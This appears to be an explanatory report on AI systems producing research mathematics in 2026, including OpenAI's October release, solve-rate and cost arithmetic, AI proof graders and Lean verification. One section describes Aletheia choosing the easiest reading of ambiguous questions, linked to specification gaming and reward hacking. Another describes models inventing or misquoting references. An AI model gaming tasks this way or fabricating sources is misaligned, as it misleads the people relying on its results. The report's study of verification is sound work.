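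The stated cost has a similar weakness because it covers only successful work. OpenAI wrote that the tokens (the units of text for which it charges) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model. This appears to be a total for all ten, although Willison took it to mean less than $2,000 for each. A mathematician must also pay for the attempts that fail, so the expected cost per result is the cost of one attempt divided by the solve rate. At $200 an attempt and a solve rate of 10%, for example, each result would cost $2,000 on average.

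OpenAI's other announcements that year also came from wider searches. In May it published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart (Shein, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). The company came across the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. The effort that led to the Navier–Stokes result in September covered every open Millennium Prize problem and "a few other high-impact problems", according to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Six of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a prize of one million dollars, were open at the time. Solving one of them is a major achievement, but the solve rate for the whole effort was well below one in six.

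Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such successes an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. One genuine example is enough to show this, even if failures go undisclosed. Those failures matter when someone uses the same example to predict how AI will do on the next problem.

### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI disclosed more about its next release, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It published results from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, along with the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing involved. It said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge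 its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all" did. If so, most of the release consists of autonomous runs, unlike OpenAI's AI-assisted entry in the first round of First Proof. Outsiders can check this for only a few results. In *On mass-produced math*, a review that appeared four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that OpenAI had published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten.

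Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classifies 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and 27% (about 100) as solved only in special cases. The remaining 10% or so (about 38) are neither. A special case can still be important. In a 199-page paper, for example, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in early October, is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. This paper did not come from the standard procedure, so three hours of computing is probably a poor estimate of how much it needed.

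About a fifth of the families (78 of 372) consist of counterexamples, which refute a conjecture by giving a case where it fails. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. A reader can often check a counterexample directly, as with the points in Problem 654, but checking a general proof may require verifying every step of a long argument.

### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the cause was a single sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. One of the withdrawn papers concerned Weil classes, a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems.

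Leech and colleagues counted 14 other manuscripts that had needed repairs by 10 October, and said this is normal in research at the frontier. The theorem still holds after a repair, so a repair is weaker evidence of unreliability than a withdrawal. But someone still has to find the flaw, and the first reader to notice it may not know that it can be repaired.

The withdrawals also show that errors in such a release are not independent. When one model produces 722 manuscripts within a few weeks, later ones may build on earlier ones that no human has read. For example, the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both of which were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error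 in either would put the larger theorem in doubt. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function, but that result is more reliable because it has a Lean proof.

### What the October figures imply

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Families of results per problem posed | 372 / 4,000 | 9.3% |
| Families classed as full solutions | 234 / 4,000 | 5.9% |
| Families classed as special cases | 100 / 4,000 | 2.5% |
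| Manuscripts withdrawn by 10 October | 3 / 722 | 0.4% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn or repaired by 10 October | 17 / 722 | 2.4% |

A later tally gives 377 families, which would raise the first figure only to 9.4%. This change is far smaller than the uncertainty about how to interpret the figures.

The 9.3% is only roughly a solve rate, because it counts families. One of the 4,000 problems may have led to several families, and one family may answer several problems. The figure also includes special cases and other partial progress. The 5.9% for full solutions is closer to what most people would understand by "solved", but it counts every one of those solutions as correct, new and an answer to the intended question. In Aletheia's trial, 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the intended question, and only five were new. A smaller share of OpenAI's solutions should fail these conditions,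 because its model was much stronger and many of its problems were famous enough for experts to know their exact meaning and history, but nobody had measured that share by October. The 5.9% is therefore an upper bound on the rate of verified, complete and new solutions, apart from the uncertainty about families.

The figure may be too low in another respect, because it comes from a standard procedure with a few hours of computing per result. A longer run might solve some of the remaining problems, as it did with Navier–Stokes.

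The choice of problems can raise or lower the success rate. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems and note that the release has apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" on a list ranked by AI systems. That is 18%, about twice the rate for the whole set, and the rate would be higher if OpenAI posed only some of the 500. The ranking is rough and the 90 may include partial results, but the comparison suggests that a problem's fame did not make it much harder for this model to solve. The difference in rates also means that the 9.3% does not apply to other lists of problems, such as the lemmas in First Proof or the obscure questions on Bloom's site.

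We cannot calculate the model's precision because we don't know how many answers it put forward as correct, including those OpenAI rejected before publication. The model may have abstained on more than 3,600 problems, or it may have produced thousands of wrong proofs that staff or other software then filtered out. A mathematician using the model without such a filter would get far more wrong proofs in the second case. The low withdrawal rate reflects the combined performance of the model and OpenAI's selection process.

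The 0.4% figure covers only the fatal errors that people found within four days, so it is not an error rate for the manuscripts. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, about 300 manuscripts had Lean proofs of their main results. That leaves roughly 420 for people to check by reading. At nine hours each, the refereeing time from Greiffenhagen's interviews, this would take one expert about 3,800 hours, or some two years of full-time work. Many of the papers are probably harder to check than an average journal article. Signal Desk reports that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release.

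If the Lean proofs are sound and none of the withdrawn papers had one, the three withdrawals amount to 0.7% of the roughly 420 manuscripts without a Lean proof. If, purely as an illustration, experts had closely read a tenth of those manuscripts by then and the rest contain errors at the same rate, about 30 of them, or 7%, would have fatal errors. Readers probably began with the most important papers, which may be either more or less reliable than the others, so even this kind of estimate needs a record of who has checked what. Xena still reported three retractions in mid-November, which is encouraging, but its significance is hard to judge without such a record.

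The failures also add to the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing is worth between $100 and $1,000. There were nearly 11 attempts for each family of results, so if a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each family cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures. Failed attempts may well have cost more, since a system that finds no proof tends to continue until it reaches its limit.

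### The 45% success rate

Leech and colleagues call the October result "insanely impressive" but lower than the 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. On its face, the comparison would mean that the company's success rate had fallen by four-fifths within weeks. Their source for the 45% is an X post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. They do not say in their summary how many problems the figure covers, who chose them or who graded the answers, and OpenAI's 6 October statement does not mention the 45%.

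A rate of 45% on the October problems would have meant about 1,800 solutions, so the two figures almost certainly come from different tests. The earlier test may have used fewer or easier problems, allowed more computing for each, or used a looser standard for success. The 45% cannot be used as a solve rate without the number of problems behind it, and the apparent decline is not evidence that the model got worse. The 45% is also unrelated to the similar share of October manuscripts that came with Lean code.

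### Trials that count failures from the start

Feng and colleagues published the full breakdown of their 200 graded answers on Terence Tao's advice. They argued that reports of AI "accelerating science" tend to be one-sided because they compare human and machine time only on problems the machine solved. This leaves out the hours people spend checking wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching the literature for unacknowledged sources. In their own trial, people spent time on all 137 flawed answers, which a report on only the five new results would have hidden. Their figures are therefore more informative than OpenAI's, although the problems were less important and the success rate was much lower.

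Another way to avoid the difficulty is to fix the list of problems in advance, as the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark does. In a companion project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI usually tests the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around the time of their release. Each model can use the web, run programs and write up to one million tokens per attempt. When a checking program accepts an answer, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page, but it raises the headline score only after a mathematician confirms the solution.

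Epoch AI gives each model four attempts at every problem, and any report of the results should include that number. If a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance is over 99%. A company that runs thousands of agents on one question can therefore announce a solution even if a single run would nearly always fail.

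## How AI-written proofs go wrong and how well AI systems catch the errors

Among the 137 flawed answers in the Erdős trial and the 22 papers that failed First Proof's second batch, some contained a false step and others relied on a source that did not support them. An answer with no mathematical error can still fail if it settles an easier question or repeats a published result. These faults need different checks. AI systems now do much of the first round of checking, and they catch some faults more reliably than others.

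### False steps that look routine

A wrong line in an AI-written proof often looks no different from the correct lines around it. A single sign error invalidated three of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. According to Fortune (2026), which drew on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, one likely source of such errors is language models' tendency to fill gaps in a long argument with plausible-sounding text. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists other common faults, including circular arguments and general claims that rest on a few small cases.

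The risk of an error grows with the length of a proof. If a proof has 300 steps and each independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole proof has about a 22% chance of being right. In July 2026 Buzzard thought that AI could not yet produce a delicate proof of 150 pages. Within three months OpenAI's model had produced a longer one, the paper on the Riemann zeta function, along with a Lean proof of the result.

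Finding a false step requires checking every line on which the conclusion depends, either by hand or with a proof assistant. A quicker test sometimes shows that there is an error, but not where it is. Buzzard's example was the claim that 131 times 137 is four million, which he can reject without a calculator because the product of two odd numbers is odd.

### Invented and misquoted references

An AI system can also cite a source for the difficult step instead of proving it. Feng and colleagues describe a model without internet access that had to prove or disprove a statement about a particular knot. The model derived its answer from "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent 2013 paper, for which it gave two authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers.

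Internet access alone did not solve the problem. After extensive training with search tools, the model invented far fewer papers, but it still misreported real ones. For example, it wrongly credited a 1976 paper with the "classical result" that in almost every whole number, each prime factor from some point on is larger than the product of all the smaller ones.

A reader can detect an invented paper in seconds by searching for its title. Detecting a misquoted theorem takes longer, because the reader must open the paper, find the theorem and compare its conditions with those in the new proof. The training therefore removed many of the false references that were easiest to detect and left the ones that take longest to check.

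### Easier questions than the one asked

When a problem is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that it wasn't the intended one. Feng and colleagues link this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of a task but misses its purpose, and to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure its developers use to train it.

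In the first round of First Proof, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia twice on the ten problems, with the same wording but a different base model each time. One run solved Problem 5. In the other, Aletheia misinterpreted the problem and answered a different question, and its checking component approved the answer.

A tendency to game the question is only one possible explanation for the misreadings. Many of the Erdős problems that Aletheia misread were ambiguous without the website's conventions. Checking the answers may also have raised the share of misreadings, because most attempts at a hard open problem fail, while an attempt at a trivial misreading usually succeeds. Misreadings would then be far more common among the answers that passed than among the drafts, so the 50 unintended readings among 63 technically correct answers probably overstate how often Aletheia misreads a question.

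Reading the proof line by line does not reveal this fault, because the proof is valid. Someone who knows why the question arose has to compare the question with what the proof establishes. A very short solution to a famous problem is a warning sign, but not a decisive one, because some neglected problems are easy.

### Known results presented as new

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom checked the details and found that the solutions were already in the literature, according to ZURB, a design company with a newsletter on AI.

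OpenAI's later systems have proved new theorems, so the episode is a poor guide to what current models can do, but the same mistake did recur. Feng and colleagues list four Erdős problems (281, 333, 397 and 1026) for which people announced an AI-assisted solution as new and later found an earlier solution, although for Problem 281 the two solutions differed. In their experience, this very rarely happens with human work. They argue that it happens with AI because many of the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them, so the earlier versions appear in passing remarks or in papers on other subjects.

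A model may also reproduce a proof from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The referees in First Proof complained about a similar problem, uncredited borrowing, although there the source was easy to identify.

Checking whether a result is new means searching the literature, and AI systems are useful for this. GPT-5 and Aletheia both found published solutions that Bloom's site had missed. Anyone about to announce a new result can ask a model to look for an earlier version first. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a solution, because an earlier author may have used different terms or not realised what the result implied.

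### Writing that experts cannot judge

Some AI-assisted work is so hard to follow that experts cannot tell whether it is right. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and described the argument in a short note. An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean formalisation gave a reason to take it seriously.

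The proof was correct, so obscurity is not evidence of error. But referees usually find errors by looking for the structure of an argument and testing its critical steps, which they cannot do if they cannot identify them. A proof assistant can still check a formal version of the proof, because the check does not depend on the exposition. Without a formal version, a referee can do little except ask for a clearer proof.

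### Drafting, criticising and revising

Many harnesses check for faults before a person sees the answer. Aletheia, for example, drafts, criticizes and revises in a cycle, and all three components call the same underlying Gemini model.

Feng and colleagues observed that a model can often find flaws in its own work if the checking call receives the finished draft without the long reasoning that led to it. They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it has to produce an answer, but not when it only has to check one. Alternatively, pages of reasoning in favour of a conclusion may lead the model to assign that conclusion too high a probability.

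The loop improved results on both of the team's benchmarks. On the 30 Olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools, higher than Gemini Deep Think scored with the same base model at any compute level the team tried. (The 95.1% reported for Aletheia came from a newer base model.) Aletheia also beat Deep Think on the PhD-level exercises at every compute level.

A further comparison used the 13 Erdős problems for which Aletheia had correctly answered the intended question. Deep Think solved eight of them, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia. This comparison overstates Aletheia's lead because it left out any problems that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia could not. On the prompts behind five research papers, where the two systems used similar amounts of computing, Deep Think essentially reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three, though with a weaker bound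 for one of them.

Abstention made little difference on the Olympiad problems, where Aletheia withheld one answer out of 30 and averaged 96% on the rest. The effect was much larger on the PhD-level exercises. The published percentages imply that Aletheia answered roughly 56 of every 100 exercises and got about 46 right. If all the drafts it withheld were wrong, a reader would find the same 46 correct answers by checking 56 instead of 100.

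The critic still approved many wrong proofs. Aletheia ran twice on First Proof and answered the same six problems each time. A majority of the experts accepted nine of the 12 answers. Of the three they rejected, one misread Problem 5, one had a critical flaw, and one was inadequate in the experts' judgment. In the Erdős trial, where Aletheia used an older and weaker base model, 68.5% of the approved answers that people could grade were fundamentally flawed.

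The weaker model explains some of this difference, but harder problems would reduce precision even if the critic stayed equally good. Let *π* be the share of drafts that are correct, *r* the share of correct drafts that the critic accepts, and *f* the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. Then the precision of the approved answers is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

How reliable an AI critic's approval is depends on how many of the drafts it checks are correct. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the drafts are correct, 90% of those it approves are correct. If only 5% are correct, as might happen on open problems, the figure falls to 32%, because there are so many more wrong drafts to approve by mistake.

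Revising a proof until a critic approves it can increase the chance of accepting a wrong proof, because the process stops the first time the critic approves a wrong draft. If a critic approved 10% of wrong drafts and judged each one independently, it would have about a 65% chance of approving at least one out of ten. This is not an estimate for any actual system, because real revisions are not independent and good criticism can repair a proof.

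Other harnesses divide the criticism among several specialised reviewers. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system for designing algorithms that imitates academic peer review. One agent, a model instance with its own instructions, develops the mathematics, and another turns it into working code. A theory reviewer looks for gaps, unstated assumptions and missing cases, and a novelty reviewer compares the work with known techniques. Further reviewers look for other weaknesses and check that the paper and the code agree. The research agents then revise the work. Together, the reviewers cover more kinds of fault than a single critic that looks only for logical errors.

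Algorithmist also found an error in a human-written paper from 2020. The paper presented methods for publishing as many as possible of the items, such as words, that many users hold, while revealing almost nothing about any individual user. Algorithmist constructed an example with three items in which one of the methods broke its privacy guarantee, and tests confirmed that the implementation failed as well. Kulkarni reports that the reviewer agents substantially improve proofs, but compares them to human peer review, which makes work more reliable without guaranteeing that it is correct.

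Anthropic has documented a stricter arrangement from a session on the Riemann hypothesis, in which one instance of its model coordinated about 60 others. Whenever an agent claimed a theorem, the coordinator sent the claim to "hostile referee agents" told to find the error. The referees could not read one another's reports, so they could not sway each other. The coordinator usually asked agents to test their arguments on a control case, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that works equally well for such a function must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it.

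### How often AI graders get it wrong

Researchers have also tested models as graders on proofs that people have already marked. They measure a grader's precision, the share of the proofs it accepts that are correct, and its recall, the share of all correct proofs that it accepts. A grader that accepts every proof has perfect recall, but its precision is just the share of proofs in the test set that are correct.

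A grader can score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues, mainly from NVIDIA and the University of British Columbia, wrote a crude rule for grading 292 competition proofs. It marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise marked it right if the text contained a row of three dashes. The rule was correct 65% of the time, more often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the strongest of them tended to separate sections with dashes. A small classifier with no real grasp of the arguments reached 75%.

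The team then tried a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, as a grader with several sets of instructions, taking the majority of five verdicts each time. The first test used 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. The second used solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half of these solutions reached the right answer, so a grader that guessed would have a precision of about 50%.

| Instructions to the grader | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
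|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 18% | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Written for proofs | 23% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Stricter, from a Gemini-based agent | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Written for proofs, after extra training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |

With the general-purpose instructions, more than four in five of the proofs the grader accepted were wrong. The stricter instructions tripled its precision but made it reject 13% of the correct proofs. Extra training that rewarded the model for agreeing with human marks more than doubled its precision on proofs but left its precision on final answers almost unchanged. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mostly learned to recognise signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, rather than to check the mathematics better.

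Stronger models do better but still accept some wrong proofs. In another test, the team gave 48 wrong proofs to GPT-5, which accepted seven, or about 15%. Neither voting over repeated verdicts nor providing a reference solution helped.

In *LemmaBench* (2026), language models tried to prove research-level lemmas from recent preprints, and other models graded the proofs. Human experts agreed with 67% to 83% of the acceptances, so between one in six and one in three of the accepted proofs were wrong. When the graders checked proofs step by step and rejected any with a failed step, they also tended to reject correct proofs for imprecise wording that a human reader would ignore.

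By August 2026 even cheap graders did fairly well on competition problems. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three inexpensive open-weight models on 1,000 proofs with human marks. When a proof passed only if all three accepted it, precision was 85.5%, so about one in seven of the proofs that passed was wrong. A majority vote gave the highest recall, 91.2%. On a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three models agreed with the human verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a quarter to a hundredth of the cost. All the graders had a correct proof and a marking scheme to work from, neither of which exists for an open problem.

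GPT-OSS-120B, one of Grayzel's successful graders, had done poorly a few months earlier. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested it and two other models as cheap checkers, but rejected them because they were either too inaccurate or strongly biased in favour of proofs by certain other models. GPT-OSS-120B may have done better in Grayzel's test because of the reference proofs. The evidence is mixed, though, since Mahdavi and colleagues found that a marking scheme barely improved their grader's precision on proofs.

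Human markers make mistakes too. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the people who marked the 292 competition proofs were right 90.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their marks in 87.7% of cases, so this set could hardly show whether a better model was more accurate than the markers. The models that did well in First Proof's third batch are probably better graders too, but none of these experiments included them.

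### Errors that the author and the checker share

A test score can overstate how much a checker improves a system, because the errors in the test may differ from those in the proofs the checker is later used on. A model that treats a false lemma as true may use it in a proof and then approve the proof for the same reason.

Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, 20 of them wrong, and a checker has caught 90% of the errors in an independent test. If the checker does equally well here, it catches 18 of the 20 and two wrong proofs get through. But if ten of the 20 errors come from misconceptions the checker shares with the model, it catches none of those ten and nine of the other ten. Then 11 wrong proofs get through, more than five times as many as the checker's test score would suggest, even though that score was accurate.

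None of these studies measured the overlap directly, but several results suggest it. GPT-5's mistakes persisted through repeated voting, which should have removed them if each verdict had gone wrong at random. Mahdavi and colleagues also averaged different models' scores to choose the best of several proofs, but this generally did no better than using the best single grader. The biases that ruled out the cheap checkers for *Not All Proofs Are Equal* show that a grader's errors can depend on which model wrote the proof, but they do not establish that the checkers shared that model's misconceptions.

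*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of AI grading on university-level mathematics, includes cases where AI graders mishandled questions that were themselves wrong. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and some models produced a "proof". Human graders gave these answers zero, noting that the statement was false, but the AI graders did not notice. Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions on minimum spanning trees (the ways to connect a network with the least total weight) were equivalent, although one did not imply the other. Several advanced models gave a counterexample, but AI graders deducted marks for not proving what the question asked. One of these graders, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, wrote that the answer showed more insight than the question but still deducted a tenth of the marks.

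These graders apparently assumed the question was correct and looked for an answer that conformed to it. This is a serious weakness on an open problem, because the conjecture may be false.

Aletheia's critic and author run on the same base model, yet the critic still improves the results, so the overlap is only partial. Using models from different companies should reduce it further. ProofCouncil's mixture of models did better than GPT-6 Astra alone in First Proof's third batch, but the test was too small to attribute the difference to the mixture. A counterexample or a control case is more dependable than another opinion, because a person or a simple program can confirm it. Once Algorithmist had produced its three-item example, nobody needed to trust its judgement to accept that the 2020 proof was wrong.

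### The Masullo manuscript

AI systems have also found problems in human work faster than any referee could. On 20 November 2026, the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. It proposed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a large family of related functions. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Vakil stressed that no AI had contributed. He reported that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor at Stanford, had been studying the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good".

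About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. One person would have had to read two pages a minute to finish the manuscript in that time. *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 财联社, lists three of the problems: a key calculation appeared to be wrong, one inference did not hold, and the part meant to reach the final conclusion contained only a placeholder.

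Masullo had not considered the draft ready for circulation. He had worked on the project for about 12 years, planned to spend roughly another year revising it, and knew the text contained many errors. Conrad told reporters that a substantial revision was under way. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that gaps and small mistakes are also common in finished human proofs. Noticing that a final argument is missing doesn't take great expertise either. The disputed calculation and the failed inference are better evidence of what the models can do.

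Even these may be less serious than they sound. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) did not take the AI analyses at face value because ChatGPT often raises grave objections to errors that are easy to fix. Persiflage had other reasons to doubt the proof, having heard sceptical accounts of Masullo's claims since about 2017.

We can also learn little from this case about how often the models raise false alarms. A 940-page draft almost certainly contains errors, so a program that objected to every long manuscript would have been right about this one too. The people who wrote to Vakil had presumably already discarded some of the models' weaker objections. A fairer test would be to give the same models a proof of similar length that experts have already accepted, and count the serious errors they report.

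## What a computer check in Lean establishes

An AI model reviewing a proof can miss an error because it shares the misconceptions of the model that made it. A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this problem because it checks each step against fixed rules of logic, however convincing the surrounding text is. People must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem a paper announces. They also found bugs in Lean itself in the summer of 2026.

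### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every mathematical statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Proving a theorem means constructing such an object. The following theorem is that if "*P* and *Q*" is true, then so is "*Q* and *P*":

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here `h` stands for a proof of "*P* and *Q*", which is a pair whose first half, `h.1`, proves *P* and whose second half, `h.2`, proves *Q*. The new proof, between angle brackets, puts the halves in the opposite order. The kernel determines that this pair proves "*Q* and *P*", compares that with the statement before `:=`, and accepts the proof because they agree. If the halves were in their original order, the pair would prove "*P* and *Q*", and Lean would report an error.

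Few people write long proofs in this form. Lean usually builds the object in stages:

1. The author, a person or an AI system, writes the statement and a proof. The proof is often a list of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "argue by induction".
2. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics, fills in details that the author left out, and produces the complete object, the proof term.
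3. The kernel computes the type of the proof term from the rules of Lean's logic and compares it with the statement.
4. If the two agree, Lean records the theorem and later proofs can use it. Otherwise the kernel rejects the proof.

A proof term's length is a poor guide to the work involved. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course, contrasts a simplifying tactic that writes out a long chain of steps with another that produces a tiny term and leaves the calculation to the kernel.

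Only the kernel's check counts towards correctness. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design", and the person or program that found the proof doesn't need to be trusted either. Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, and the answer is equally right however it was found. The kernel likewise checks a proof term without any information about its origin. A language model can therefore submit a thousand faulty proofs without using up any expert's time.

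### Buzzard's four questions

In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about Lean code before treating a theorem as proved, particularly if an AI system wrote the code. One tool that helps answer them is comparator, which checks whether Lean code proves exactly the theorem stated in a separate, trusted file.

| Question | Who or what can answer it | What remains unchecked |
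|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A mathematician who can read Lean | Any definitions the reader did not examine |
| Does the code compile? | The Lean compiler, on a large enough machine | Missing steps, added axioms and altered notation |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Comparator | The trusted statement and the kernel |
| Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Independently written kernels | Bugs that the kernels share |

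Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's October release would fail any of these tests, but for many of the papers, nobody had yet run them all.

### Does the Lean statement match the informal one?

Buzzard's example of a mismatch is a faulty formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3, but his formal version begins "for all natural numbers". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false. Lean accepts it as a grammatical statement, but nobody can prove it, so someone would probably notice the mistake during formalisation.

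A mismatch is harder to notice if it makes the statement easy to prove. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A plausible formal version is that above every number *N* there are two different primes whose difference is at most 2:

```
def TwinPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2
```

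This formal statement has nothing to do with twin primes, though it looks right because two different primes above 2 cannot differ by 1. Lean defines subtraction of natural numbers so that the answer is never negative, which makes 5 − 7 equal to 0. If we take any two different primes above *N* and call the smaller one *p*, then *p* − *q* is 0, which is at most 2. The statement therefore follows from the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would be right to accept the proof. Replacing the last two conditions with *q* = *p* + 2 repairs the statement.

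A Lean expert would spot this mistake quickly because the statement is only three lines long. Many research theorems use concepts that Mathlib does not yet define, so their formal statements depend on long files of new definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Another of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which the company Axiom has formalised. The formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence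 that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it.

This argument offers some protection against mistakes that would make the formal statement false. If the library defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and Lean should not accept any proof of the resulting false statement. The argument gives less protection against mistakes that weaken the statement. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, for example, the theorem would cover fewer groups than it should and would still be provable.

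Mathematicians can learn to check statements in their own field fairly quickly. Taylor took about 10 hours of Lean classes, in which he was "likely the *worst* student", and could later confirm that AI systems had formalised his papers correctly. But he already knew exactly what his theorems should mean, and someone reading another author's AI-generated code may not.

*The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, describes a small audit in which the most common fault was a mismatch between the site's text and its proofs. AI models used Buzzard's questions to audit the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, and another 20 possible mismatches awaited review. AI agents did the reading, so the counts may be off, but they suggest that a set of proofs can pass every kernel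 check and still come with many misleading descriptions.

### The Lean code in OpenAI's October release

Leech and colleagues had reported on 10 October that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all. In some cases it proved only intermediate results. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had the impression that the company had published the papers while some formalisations were still incomplete.

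One of the 38 concerns Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture. In commutative algebra, multiplicity is a whole number that measures how complicated a geometric object is near a point. The conjecture is that this number cannot decrease when we pass from one algebraic system to another in a particular well-behaved way. OpenAI's paper presents a proof with no restriction on the dimension or on the kinds of numbers involved. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the full conjecture, though Buzzard called this an impressive achievement in itself. The general proof may well be right, but the Lean code does not check it, so people still have to check it by reading.

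theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mastodon, believed that the same was true of the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates geometric spaces to algebraic structures.

Buzzard's count leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. If each belongs to a separate manuscript, they cover 35% of the 722 manuscripts and leave about 470 to check by hand. The Verge's figure implies roughly 420. Someone must also confirm that the 252 formal statements correctly express the manuscripts' results.

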